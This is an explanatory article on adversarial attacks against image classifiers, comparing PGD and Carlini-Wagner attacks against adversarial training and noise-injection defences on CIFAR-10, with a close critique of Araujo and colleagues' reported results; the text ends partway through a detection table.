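# Adversarial training and noise injection against minimum-norm attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's

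## The two kinds of attack and the two defences

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Most research on adversarial examples deals with images. An image classifier is usually a neural network that takes an image's pixel values, computes a score for each class on a fixed list, and outputs the class with the highest score. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too small for a person to notice can alter the output. Researchers have since published many attacks, which are procedures for finding such changes, and many defences, most of which failed once someone tried a better attack.

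Adversarial training means training the classifier on inputs attacked afresh at each step. Noise injection means adding random noise to the computation when the classifier predicts, and usually during training too. Some experiments that ran the same attacks against both defences found that noise injection held up better against attacks that search for the smallest change that causes an error, while adversarial training held up better against attacks that may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. This could reflect a real difference between the defences, but it could also result from how the two kinds of attack work and how people score them.

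Nearly all the experiments use one of three image datasets: MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes).

### Measuring a change to a picture

The original picture x is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and the perturbation δ is the list of amounts added to those values. The l2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.

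In a picture with four pixels, the perturbation (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, 0.03) has an l-infinity norm of 0.03 and an l2 norm of √(4 × 0.0009) = 0.06. For the perturbation (0.06, 0, 0, 0), both norms are 0.06. The two perturbations are equally large in l2, but the second is twice as large as the first in l-infinity.

The gap widens with more pixels. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, give the standard limits for CIFAR-10 as 8/255 in l-infinity (8 steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale) and 0.5 in l2. A perturbation that changes every value by the full l-infinity limit has an l2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit. A perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.5 changes each value by little more than 2/255 if it is spread evenly, but an attacker who put all of it into one value could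 move that value by half its range.

The norm is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, and so can compute gradients, which measure how fast each output changes as each pixel value changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send in images and look at the outputs, or build a substitute network and hope that images that fool it also fool the target. The attacker may aim for one particular wrong class (a targeted attack) or accept any wrong class (an untargeted attack).

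Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, describe two ways to frame the search for an adversarial perturbation as an optimisation problem. A fixed-budget attack maximises the classifier's loss, which grows as the network does worse on the true label, while keeping the perturbation's norm within a budget ε. A minimum-norm attack looks for the perturbation with the smallest norm that makes the classifier err. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a realistic network, so all attacks approximate the solution, some much better than others.

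### Projected gradient descent

The standard fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. The attacker repeats one update:

x(k+1) = Π [ x(k) + α · sign( ∇L(θ, x(k), y) ) ]

Here L is the loss, θ is the network's weights, y is the true label, α is the step size and Π is the projection. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, and moves each value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every value moves by the same amount, which is the best use of a step when the only limit is on the largest change.

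The step may take the picture outside the ball, the set of all pictures within distance ε of the original, and the projection moves it back to the nearest point inside. In l-infinity the ball is a box, so the projection clips each value separately. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, ε is 8 and the step is 2. If the random start puts the pixel at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection clips to 108, where it stays. In l2 the attacker steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a set length, and shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it grows longer than that.

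To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures. The runs ended at many different places, but the final losses were tightly bunched, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their results are decent evidence for this in networks without randomness, the only kind they tested.

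PGD returns a point within a set radius ε of the original picture, and the attack succeeds if the network misclassifies that point. The update does not penalise larger perturbations within the radius, and it continues to increase the loss after the label has changed. The point therefore often lies well past the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes. Running PGD over a test set gives the network's accuracy at ε.

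### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner introduced the best-known minimum-norm attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017). They designed it to test defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks succeeded on every picture. They built versions for three norms, and "C&W" alone normally means the l2 version.

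The attacker wants the smallest δ for which the network puts x + δ in a chosen class t. Gradient descent cannot use that condition directly, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful slope. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a smoother penalty f and folded everything into one objective:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( [largest Z(x′)ᵢ among classes i ≠ t] − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

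The norm is l2, and the Z values are the logits, the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. With κ at zero, f is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target class's logit, and it is zero once the target's logit is at least as high. Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties, and this one worked best. The quality of the results differed by a factor of three between the best and worst penalties. Some penalties that used probabilities had a gradient of about one millionth near the original picture and about one half near the adversarial example, so no single constant c worked throughout the optimisation.

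Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Instead of clipping, the attacker writes the new picture as

x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

and optimises over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid picture, and an ordinary optimiser (they used one called Adam) can run without interruption.

The constant c sets how heavily the attack penalises failing to fool the network. If c is too low, the distance term dominates and the image hardly changes, while if it is too high, the optimiser crosses the boundary quickly and ends up farther from the original image than necessary. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but found worse solutions. The attacker therefore runs a binary search, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure, and keeps the closest adversarial example found. In their comparison of penalties, Carlini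 and Wagner used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each.

The parameter κ controls how confidently the network misclassifies the adversarial example. At κ = 0, the penalty stops changing once the target class's logit matches the highest of the others. After that, only the distance term affects the optimisation, and it moves the image back towards the original, so the result lies almost exactly on the decision boundary. With a positive κ, the penalty keeps falling until the target's logit leads by κ, which gives a more confident error at a larger distance. Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero for their main attack. They proposed high-confidence examples for testing whether an adversarial example made on one network also fools another.

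C&W returns an altered picture and its distance from the original. Since the attack doesn't limit the size of the change, it should succeed on every picture, so researchers compare networks by the distance. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) say that researchers usually score PGD by how often it succeeds within a given radius, and C&W by the median distance over the test pictures.

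Mądry and colleagues also report results for "CW", but they ran PGD with Carlini and Wagner's margin as the loss and the usual fixed l-infinity budget. On CIFAR-10 this attack left their network with 46.8% accuracy, against 45.8% for ordinary PGD. Because the budget was fixed, these results don't measure minimum distances.

### The robustness curve

A robustness curve plots accuracy under attack against the permitted perturbation size, which puts the results of both kinds of attack on the same scale. The height of the curve at ε is the share of pictures with d(x) greater than ε, where d(x) is the smallest distance at which an attack fooled the network on picture x, or zero if the network misclassifies x without any attack. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve. For a fixed-budget attack, Dong and colleagues search for the smallest ε at which it succeeds on each picture, which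 in effect turns it into a brute-force minimum-norm attack. With either kind of attack, the curve is only an upper bound on the network's real robustness, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation. Curves of different networks can also cross, so which network looks more robust can depend on the ε chosen. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of their 20 defended networks moved by at least five places in the ranking.

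### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues write the aim of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, typically an l-infinity ball, and E is the average over pictures and their labels. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer one by choosing weights that keep that loss low. In practice, the defender takes a batch of training pictures, runs PGD on each against the current network, and then makes an ordinary training step on the attacked pictures with their true labels. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, so each training step needed seven extra rounds of gradients.

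Training on the attacked pictures can lower the min-max objective even though the worst perturbation changes with the weights. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient taken at the inner maximum gives a descent direction for the outer problem. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Real networks provide neither, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily in the reported experiments.

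The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its accuracy fell to 45.8%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on gradients that were missing, wrong or random, which makes an attack fail without making the network robust. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not have this problem.

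The formula promises nothing about perturbations outside S. Whether training against an l-infinity ball also helps against l2 attacks is a matter for experiment.

### Noise injection

A defender can add noise to the input, the activations or the weights. For input noise, the defender adds a random number to each pixel value before the image enters the network, usually from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Activation noise is added to the outputs of layers inside the network, as in *Learn2Perturb* (2020), where training also sets how much noise to add. For weight noise, the defender draws the weights afresh around their learned values for each prediction. The defender normally trains with the noise switched on so that the network learns to work with it.

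A noisy network can classify a picture in two ways. A single-draw classifier draws the noise once and returns the resulting label, so the same picture can get different labels on different runs. A smoothed classifier returns the class predicted most often over many noisy copies of the input. In principle its prediction is fixed, and it allows the defender to prove a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation can change the prediction. In practice the defender estimates the most frequent class from a finite number of draws.

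Some defences average the network's scores over the noise instead of counting votes. Random self-ensemble, which Dong and colleagues tested, does this with noise inside the model. The defence in *Stochastic Security* (2020) also averages scores, but it applies a random transformation to each picture before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Averaging and voting usually give the same answer, though a few very confident draws can outweigh the majority in an average.

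Suppose a single-draw classifier gets a clean picture right 95% of the time. An attacker who submits 100 barely altered copies and stops at the first error will succeed with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, even if the alterations do nothing to raise the error rate. *Stochastic Security* makes this objection to single-draw testing and recommends that evaluators judge an attack against the averaged classifier, with enough draws to make the average stable (about 150 for its own defence). That is sound advice if the defender deploys the averaged classifier. But a defender who deploys single draws is exposed to those random errors, so the right measure is then the probability that a given picture fools the network on a fresh draw.

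Noise also makes the attacker's gradients less reliable. Under the white-box convention that Athalye and colleagues use, the attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the draw that the classifier will make, so a gradient computed on one draw may be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average instead. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the attacker draws the noise many times at each step, computes a gradient for each draw, and moves along the mean. *Learn2Perturb* used 80 draws per PGD step. At that rate, a 20-step attack needs 1,600 gradients per picture, and C&W with 20 rounds of 10,000 steps would need 16 million, which gives evaluators a strong reason to run a less thorough attack. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) also points out that more draws improve EOT's estimate of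 the gradient at the current point but give no information about the gradient a short distance away, and the attacker needs both on a bumpy loss surface.

### The strongest minimum-norm attacks today

Papers on noise injection still tend to report C&W as their minimum-norm attack, but it is no longer the best. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per picture. It scored each implementation by how close its robustness curve came to the curve obtained by taking the best result of any attack on each picture, with 100 meaning that it always matched the best. In l2 on CIFAR-10, DDN ("decoupling direction and norm") and APGD combined with a search over budgets tied for first place with 92.9. DDN widens or narrows its search radius after each step depending on whether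 the current picture fools the network, and APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. DDN also came first on ImageNet.

For C&W, the score depended heavily on the network under attack and on whose code the evaluator had installed.

| CIFAR-10 network in *AttackBench* | Best l2 attack | C&W, best library | C&W, worst library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.9 | 96.0 | 65.3 |
| Adversarially trained, extra data | 98.4 | 95.5 | 68.8 |
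| Adversarially trained, calibrated confidence | 98.0 | 95.2 | 44.8 |
| Obfuscated gradients | 95.8 | 79.0 | 58.0 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 60.3 | 44.0 |

A good implementation of C&W is nearly as strong as any other attack on the undefended and adversarially trained networks. It falls well behind on the other two, one of which has gradients that are hard to follow. The limit of 2,000 passes explains part of this gap, since C&W originally took far more steps. It can't explain all of it, because Brendel and colleagues tried up to 96 settings of C&W on each network and still found large gaps. Their own attack starts from a misclassified picture and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. On the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, it gave a median l2 distance of 1.15, compared with 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for C&W, so C&W alone would have made the network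 look almost three times as robust as it was. The choice of attack hardly mattered on the CIFAR-10 counterpart, where the three figures were 0.72, 0.73 and 0.75.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) again name DDN and APGD among the few attacks that consistently perform best, together with PDPGD and, for perturbations that change only a few pixels, σ-zero. Scionis and colleagues later combined attacks, keeping the best result for each picture. Their strongest l2 combination was PDGD, ALMA and a minimum-norm version of APGD, chosen from candidates that did not include C&W. On 12 of 13 networks held back for testing, it traced the l2 robustness curve at least as closely as AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that public leaderboards use.

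None of these rankings comes from noisy networks. The nine networks in *AttackBench* are all deterministic, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the attacks they compare, all white-box and gradient-based, do not accurately evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients. It is therefore reasonable to guess that DDN also beats C&W on a classifier that draws fresh noise at every step, but these benchmarks do not establish it.

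## The CIFAR-10 comparison that found the asymmetry

Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training*, wanted to build one network that withstands both l-infinity and l2 attacks. They first ran the same attacks on adversarially trained networks and on networks with injected noise, and found that each defence did better against a different kind of attack. They rewrote the paper twice in 2020. The February version has the fullest results, while the December version, which has a new title, omits the results that show the asymmetry.

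### How they ran the comparison

Every network in the February version is a Wide ResNet 28-10, a common image classifier with 28 layers, most of them ten times as wide as in the basic design. Araujo and colleagues trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and ran three untargeted white-box attacks:

- PGD in l-infinity, with 20 steps and a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255)
- PGD in l2, with 20 steps and a budget of 0.83
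- C&W in l2, with 60 steps and no budget

They chose an l2 limit of 0.83 because, with 3,072 pixel values, an l2 ball of that radius has about the same volume as an l-infinity ball of radius 0.031. That limit is two thirds larger than the usual 0.5, so accuracy under l2 attack should be lower here than in most other papers. Sixty steps is few for C&W, whose inventors used 10,000 in each round of their search.

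The noisy networks are single-draw classifiers that add noise to the picture, and Araujo and colleagues attacked them with EOT.

Araujo and colleagues tried Gaussian noise and uniform noise. Earlier work on noise injection had mostly used Gaussian and Laplace noise, which both belong to a family of distributions with density proportional to exp(−|z/s|ᵖ). Laplace noise has p = 1 and Gaussian noise has p = 2. As p grows, the density approaches a constant between −s and s and zero outside, which is uniform noise. The l-infinity norm is likewise the limit of the lp norms as p grows, so the team tested whether uniform noise would protect against l-infinity attacks.

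### What each defence achieved

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is the lowest of the three accuracies under attack.

| Network | Clean | PGD l-infinity | PGD l2 | C&W l2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| l-infinity adversarial training | 85 | 43 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| l2 adversarial training | 85 | 37 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise | 79 | 23 | 34 | 33 | 23 |
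| Uniform noise | 87 | 22 | 36 | 53 | 22 |

Both adversarially trained networks did far better than both noisy ones against PGD in l-infinity. The order reversed against C&W, which fooled the adversarially trained networks on every picture, while the network with uniform noise still classified 53% correctly.

Noise had an advantage only against C&W, so the difference between l-infinity and l2 doesn't explain the results. Against PGD in l2, shown in the middle column, the noisy networks scored 34% and 36%, while the l2 adversarially trained network scored 52% and even the one trained only on l-infinity attacks scored 37%.

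Uniform noise didn't help against l-infinity attacks either, scoring 22% to Gaussian noise's 23%. It did much better than Gaussian noise against C&W, but the shape of the distribution may have little to do with it. The Gaussian network lost 15 points of clean accuracy and the uniform one only 7, so the two may also differ in how strongly the noise disturbs the network.

Araujo and colleagues conclude that a defence built for one norm is "inadequate" against attacks in the other, because an l2 ball and an l-infinity ball of equal volume hardly overlap in thousands of dimensions. Their PGD results support a weaker conclusion. Training on l2 attacks raised accuracy against l-infinity PGD from 0% to 37%, close to the 43% achieved by training on l-infinity attacks. Training on l-infinity attacks transferred less well, giving 37% accuracy against l2 PGD compared with 52% for training on l2 attacks,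 but this was still well above zero. Only the C&W results suggest that adversarial training gives no protection outside its own norm.

The 2019 version had found the same pattern with different settings. It used 40 steps of C&W and 50 draws of noise for each gradient. An adversarially trained network kept 40.0% accuracy against l-infinity PGD and 5.6% against C&W, while a network with Gaussian noise kept 35.6% against PGD and 48.9% against C&W. Araujo and colleagues wrote that adversarial training offered "no protection whatsoever" against l2 attacks, although C&W was the only l2 attack they had run.

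The l-infinity figures from 2019 deserve little weight. The budget was 0.3, with pixel values between −1 and 1, but PGD took ten steps of 0.02, which can move a value by at most 0.2 from where it starts. Most of the attack's perturbations therefore probably fell short of the budget. With more draws, the noisy network's accuracy against l-infinity attacks dropped, so some of its apparent robustness had come from a weak attack. The l-infinity gap between the two defences was under 5 points in 2019 and about 20 points in February 2020.

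### Combining the defences

If adversarial training protects against PGD and noise protects against C&W, combining them might protect against both. Araujo and colleagues tested three such combinations.

Mixed adversarial training (MAT) uses both l-infinity and l2 attacks during training. For each training picture, the defender runs PGD once in each norm. In the version called MAT-Rand, the defender then picks one of the two attacked pictures at random and trains on it. In MAT-Max, the defender always trains on the one with the higher loss:

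MAT-Rand: min over θ of E [ average over p in {2, ∞} of max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ εₚ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

MAT-Max: min over θ of E [ max over p in {2, ∞} of max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ εₚ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

MAT-Rand kept 40% accuracy against l-infinity PGD and 55% against l2 PGD, and MAT-Max kept 37% and 50%. Both had a clean accuracy of 80%, 5 points below ordinary adversarial training, and training took about two days on four GPUs instead of one. Oddly, MAT-Max did worse than MAT-Rand in both norms, although it always trains on the harder example. The results only partly support the claim by Araujo and colleagues that MAT is more robust than ordinary adversarial training against both PGD attacks. MAT-Rand beat l2 adversarial training by 3 points in both norms, but l-infinity adversarial training scored 43% in its own norm, more than either version of MAT. MAT-Max did not beat either single-norm network in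 the norm that network was trained on. MAT failed against C&W, as ordinary adversarial training had.

Mixed noise injection (MNI) draws noise from a mixture of distributions. Like noise of a single kind, it gave fair results against C&W and poor ones against l-infinity PGD. The poor l-infinity result is unsurprising, since neither distribution had done well there on its own.

Randomised adversarial training (RAT) puts the noise inside the min-max problem:

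min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ + η), y ) ]

Here f is the network and η is the noise. The attack on each training image targets the noisy network. The defender then trains on the attacked image with the noise on, and keeps it on when the network predicts. There are four versions, because the attack can use either norm and the noise can be Gaussian or uniform.

| RAT version | Clean | PGD l-infinity | PGD l2 | C&W l2 | Lowest |
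|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity attacks, Gaussian noise | 74 | 35 | 43 | 30 | 30 |
| l-infinity attacks, uniform noise | 80 | 40 | 39 | 41 | 39 |
| l2 attacks, Gaussian noise | 79 | 23 | 34 | 33 | 23 |
| l2 attacks, uniform noise | 87 | 22 | 37 | 34 | 22 |

Araujo and colleagues ranked the defences by their lowest accuracy across the three attacks because they wanted a network that withstands whichever attack is used. An attacker who knows the defence will choose the attack that works best against it. An average would also hide complete failures. For example, l2 adversarial training fails every time against one of the attacks, yet its average accuracy is about 30%, the same as for Gaussian noise. RAT with l-infinity attacks and uniform noise had the highest minimum, 39%. The paper's text ranks Gaussian noise on its own second, but its minimum is 23%, lower than the 30% for RAT with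 l-infinity attacks and Gaussian noise.

Even this measure favors the defender, because an attacker can choose a different attack for each picture. Three attacks that each leave about 40% accuracy may together leave much less if they fail on different pictures.

The ranking also depends heavily on C&W. Compared with plain l-infinity adversarial training, the top-ranked version of RAT lost 5 points of clean accuracy and 3 points against l-infinity PGD, and gained 2 points against l2 PGD. Those changes alone would hardly justify adding noise. RAT came first because it scored 41% against C&W, where adversarial training scored 0%, so the case for it depends on whether that 41% measures real robustness.

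### Two pairs of nearly identical results

RAT with l2 attacks gives almost the same results as noise alone. With Gaussian noise, all four accuracies are the same to the nearest point. With uniform noise, clean accuracy and accuracy against l-infinity PGD are the same, and accuracy against l2 PGD differs by one point.

On a network without noise, l2 adversarial training raised accuracy against l2 PGD from 0% to 52% and lowered clean accuracy by 9 points. Added to noise, it apparently did neither, which is hard to believe of networks trained in such different ways. The noise may have swamped the l2 perturbations during training, so that the network learned nothing from them. A mistake may also have left the adversarial part of the training switched off, or someone may have copied results into the wrong place. We can't tell which from the published numbers, so they are weak evidence that combining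 l2 adversarial training with noise doesn't help.

The one large difference is in the C&W scores for uniform noise, which are 53% without l2 adversarial training and 34% with it. If the two networks are almost the same, as the other three figures suggest, then similar networks received C&W scores 19 points apart. Random selection of test pictures would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points, even with only 1,000 pictures. The 53% is the most striking figure in favour of noise, but the unexplained gap is a good reason not to rely on its exact size.

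### The version of December 2020

The same four researchers, Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, presented the later paper, *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, in September 2020 at a workshop on machine learning for cybersecurity. It reprints the accuracies for clean images and for both PGD attacks, but leaves out those for C&W. The researchers write that they focus on fixed-budget attacks and use C&W mainly to learn where adversarial examples lie. The paper also omits their February description of C&W as the strongest known method of its kind.

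Without the C&W results, the order changes:

| Defence | PGD l-infinity | PGD l2 | Lowest of these two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAT-Rand | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| RAT, l-infinity attacks, uniform noise | 40 | 39 | 39 |
| l2 adversarial training | 37 | 52 | 37 |
| l-infinity adversarial training | 43 | 37 | 37 |
| Uniform noise | 22 | 36 | 22 |

Araujo and colleagues now rank MAT-Rand above every version of RAT. Its lead is one point when the defences are compared by their lowest accuracy, but 16 points in l2. They describe noise injection as "often less efficient" than adversarial training, and call adversarial training and its variants the best defence so far. They also credit RAT to an earlier paper by Hadi Salman and colleagues, though they had introduced it as their own in 2019.

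The December version keeps part of the old conclusion, that noise is more effective against l2 attacks. Noisy networks did do better in l2 than in l-infinity, but the claim is false as a comparison with adversarial training, which beat noise in both norms in every remaining result. The researchers also still favour defences with provable guarantees, which noise can offer, although they concede that these guarantees are too small to stop strong attacks.

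Araujo's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices*, reprints the December results and ranking, again without the C&W accuracies. So the asymmetry rests on results that the researchers published in 2019 and February 2020 but left out of their later accounts of the same comparison. They did not retract these results, and nothing in the later versions suggests they thought the numbers were wrong.

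### 52% against one l2 attack and 0% against another

PGD in l2 and C&W measure distance in the same way, and both had full access to the l2 adversarially trained network. PGD failed on 52% of the images and C&W on none. For each image where PGD failed, either PGD missed an adversarial example within a distance of 0.83, or the one C&W found was farther away than that.

*On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (2020) trained the same architecture on l-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255, then ran C&W for 200 steps with a limit on the l2 distance. The network kept 47.7% accuracy with a limit of 0.6 and 33.4% with a limit of 0.8. In the February comparison, a network trained in much the same way kept 37% against l2 PGD at 0.83. The two attacks agree to within a few points at similar distances, so PGD can't have missed much. On ImageNet, an adversarially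 trained network kept 30.7%, 16.8% and 9.9% as the limit on C&W rose from 1 to 2 to 3. These results suggest that the zeros came more from the missing distance limit than from a better search.

One earlier result seems to contradict the zeros, but it may come from a fixed-budget attack rather than a minimum-norm one. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019), which Pinot, Meunier and Araujo wrote with others, reports 46.8% accuracy under C&W for adversarial training, with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Both figures exactly match those that Mądry and colleagues published for their own network, which they tested with a fixed-budget attack they called "CW".

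C&W's lack of a distance limit cannot explain the results for noise. An attack that can move any distance should do at least as well as one that must stay within 0.83, but C&W did worse on the network with uniform noise, leaving 53% accuracy where PGD left 36%.

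## Where l2 and l-infinity adversarial examples lie

Araujo and colleagues explain their results by the tiny overlap between l2 and l-infinity balls of equal volume. If l2 attacks find adversarial examples in one ball and l-infinity attacks find theirs in the other, a defence that removes errors from one ball may remove none from the other. The theorem behind this explanation is correct, although the paper's figures for it are wrong. It is much less clear that the theorem describes real attacks, which don't pick perturbations at random.

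### The theorem and its proof

By the theorem, if an l-infinity ball and an l2 ball in d dimensions have the same volume, the share of that volume lying in both goes to zero as d grows.

For the proof, set the l-infinity radius to 1. The ball is then a cube with sides of length 2 and a volume of 2ᵈ. An l2 ball of radius r has volume π^(d/2) · rᵈ / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The two volumes are equal when

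r = (2/√π) · Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d) ≈ √(2d/(πe))

The approximation comes from Stirling's formula for large factorials. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and r is about 26.8. An l-infinity budget of 0.031 therefore corresponds to an l2 radius of 26.8 × 0.031 = 0.83, which is the limit in the February comparison. The corners of the cube are much farther out, at √3072 × 0.031 = 1.72.

Now pick a random point in the cube of radius 1. Each coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1, and its square averages 1/3, so the squared length of the point averages d/3. The point lies in the l2 ball only if its squared length is at most r², or about 0.234d. A sum of thousands of independent terms rarely strays far from its average. For CIFAR-10 the average is 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 17, and the l2 ball ends at 719, some 18 standard deviations lower. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a sum of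 bounded independent terms can stray that far, gives

share in both balls ≤ exp( −(2/(πe) − 1/3)² · d )

apart from smaller terms in the exponent. The bracket isn't zero, so the share shrinks exponentially with d.

A random point in the l2 ball also almost always lies outside the l-infinity cube. With a radius of 0.83, such a point changes a typical pixel value by about 0.015, half the l-infinity limit of 0.031. But around 120 of the 3,072 values change by more than the limit, and a single one is enough to put the point outside the cube. In two dimensions, a disc and a square of equal area can share about 91% of that area, so a drawing on paper wrongly suggests that the ball and the cube mostly overlap.

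### Recomputing the bound

The term (2/(πe) − 1/3)² is about 0.0098. Multiplying it by 3,072, the number of dimensions in a CIFAR-10 image, gives 30.2, and e^−30.2 is about 10^−13. But Araujo and colleagues give the bound for CIFAR-10 as 10^−578.

That number seems to come from the February version, where the proof has 2/3 instead of 1/3. The integral of x² from −1 to 1 is 2/3, and the average is half of that, so the researchers probably forgot to divide by the length of the interval. With 2/3, the bound for CIFAR-10 becomes about e^−575, or 10^−250. The 575 is close to the 578 in their table, which suggests they also wrote a power of e as a power of ten. In December they corrected the constant in the proof but kept the old table.

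Hoeffding's inequality is loose here, so the real overlap is far smaller than 10^−13. A Chernoff bound, which uses the exact distribution of the squared coordinates, gives about 10^−80. The difference does not affect the argument, because both bounds are practically zero and the limit still holds.

### Where the attacks end up

The volume share would be the right measure if adversarial examples were spread uniformly through the ball. Araujo and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and argue from measurements that a defender fares no better against real attacks.

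Attacks follow the gradient to particular points in the ball. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard calculation for a loss that is roughly linear near the picture, with gradient g. Within an l-infinity budget ε, the best perturbation changes each pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, which puts it at a corner of the cube. This raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. Within an l2 budget ε, the best perturbation points along g and raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂. Both perturbations lie on the surface of their ball, at a point that depends on the network. Araujo and colleagues remark in a footnote to the December version that PGD's examples all lie in a very small part of the ball.

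They measured the average size of PGD's perturbations on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Network | Average l2 norm | Average l-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD l2 | Undefended | 0.83 | 0.075 |
| PGD l2 | l-infinity adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| PGD l-infinity | Undefended | 1.40 | 0.031 |
| PGD l-infinity | l2 adversarial training | 1.64 | 0.031 |

Each attack used its whole budget and ended outside the other ball. The l-infinity examples for the l2-trained network came close to the corners, at 1.72. (The February table places all the l-infinity examples inside the l2 ball, but their average l2 norms are far above 0.83 and the text has them outside, so two rows of the table must have changed places.)

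After l-infinity training, the largest change to any single value in an l2 perturbation rose from 0.075 to 0.20. A perturbation of length 0.83 must alter at least about 120 values if none may change by more than 0.075, but 18 are enough if the limit is 0.20. The attack apparently concentrated the perturbation in fewer values. This makes sense because l-infinity training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in many values at once, so larger changes to a few values work better.

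The C&W measurements fit the theory less well. On the undefended network, 70% of C&W's adversarial examples lay inside the l-infinity ball, whereas practically none would if l2 examples were spread by volume. The norm can't be the reason, because PGD in l2 put none there on an undefended network. C&W looks for the smallest successful perturbation, which on an undefended network is often small enough to fit in both balls. Any perturbation with an l2 norm of up to 0.031 lies in both. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so the volume share is almost no guide to the region near the original picture, where a minimum-norm attack searches.

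After l-infinity training, the share of C&W's examples inside the l-infinity ball fell to 29%. Araujo and colleagues write that the other 71% were still inside the l2 ball, and conclude that the training gave no extra robustness. But many of C&W's examples were probably farther away than 0.83 in l2 distance, judging by how accurate a similarly trained network remained against a distance-limited C&W attack. The December version charts C&W's examples at different l2 radii, but this doesn't settle the question, because the chart uses an l-infinity radius of 0.3, about ten times the usual one, and l2 radii that apparently run up to √3072 times that, or 16.6. An example could count as inside the l2 ball on this chart and still be far beyond 0.83.

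### Distance from the decision boundary

Li, Wang and Wu (2020) compared adversarial examples by how close they lie to the decision boundary in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?* They measured this by the l2 norm of the loss gradient, using the network's own prediction as the label. The gradient is tiny far from the boundary, where the network is confident, and large near it, where two classes have similar scores. Li and colleagues reasoned that an attack that minimises the l2 norm of the perturbation will stop close to the boundary, so the gradient at its examples should be unusually large.

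They trained one detector on gradients and another on pixel values to tell adversarial examples from clean pictures. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 as AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random adversarial example than to a random clean picture. Guessing would give 0.5. FGSM is a one-step fixed-budget attack, and DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack that approximates the decision boundary as locally flat.

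| Attack | Gradient detector | Pixel detector |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| PGD, untargeted | 0.86 | 1.00 |
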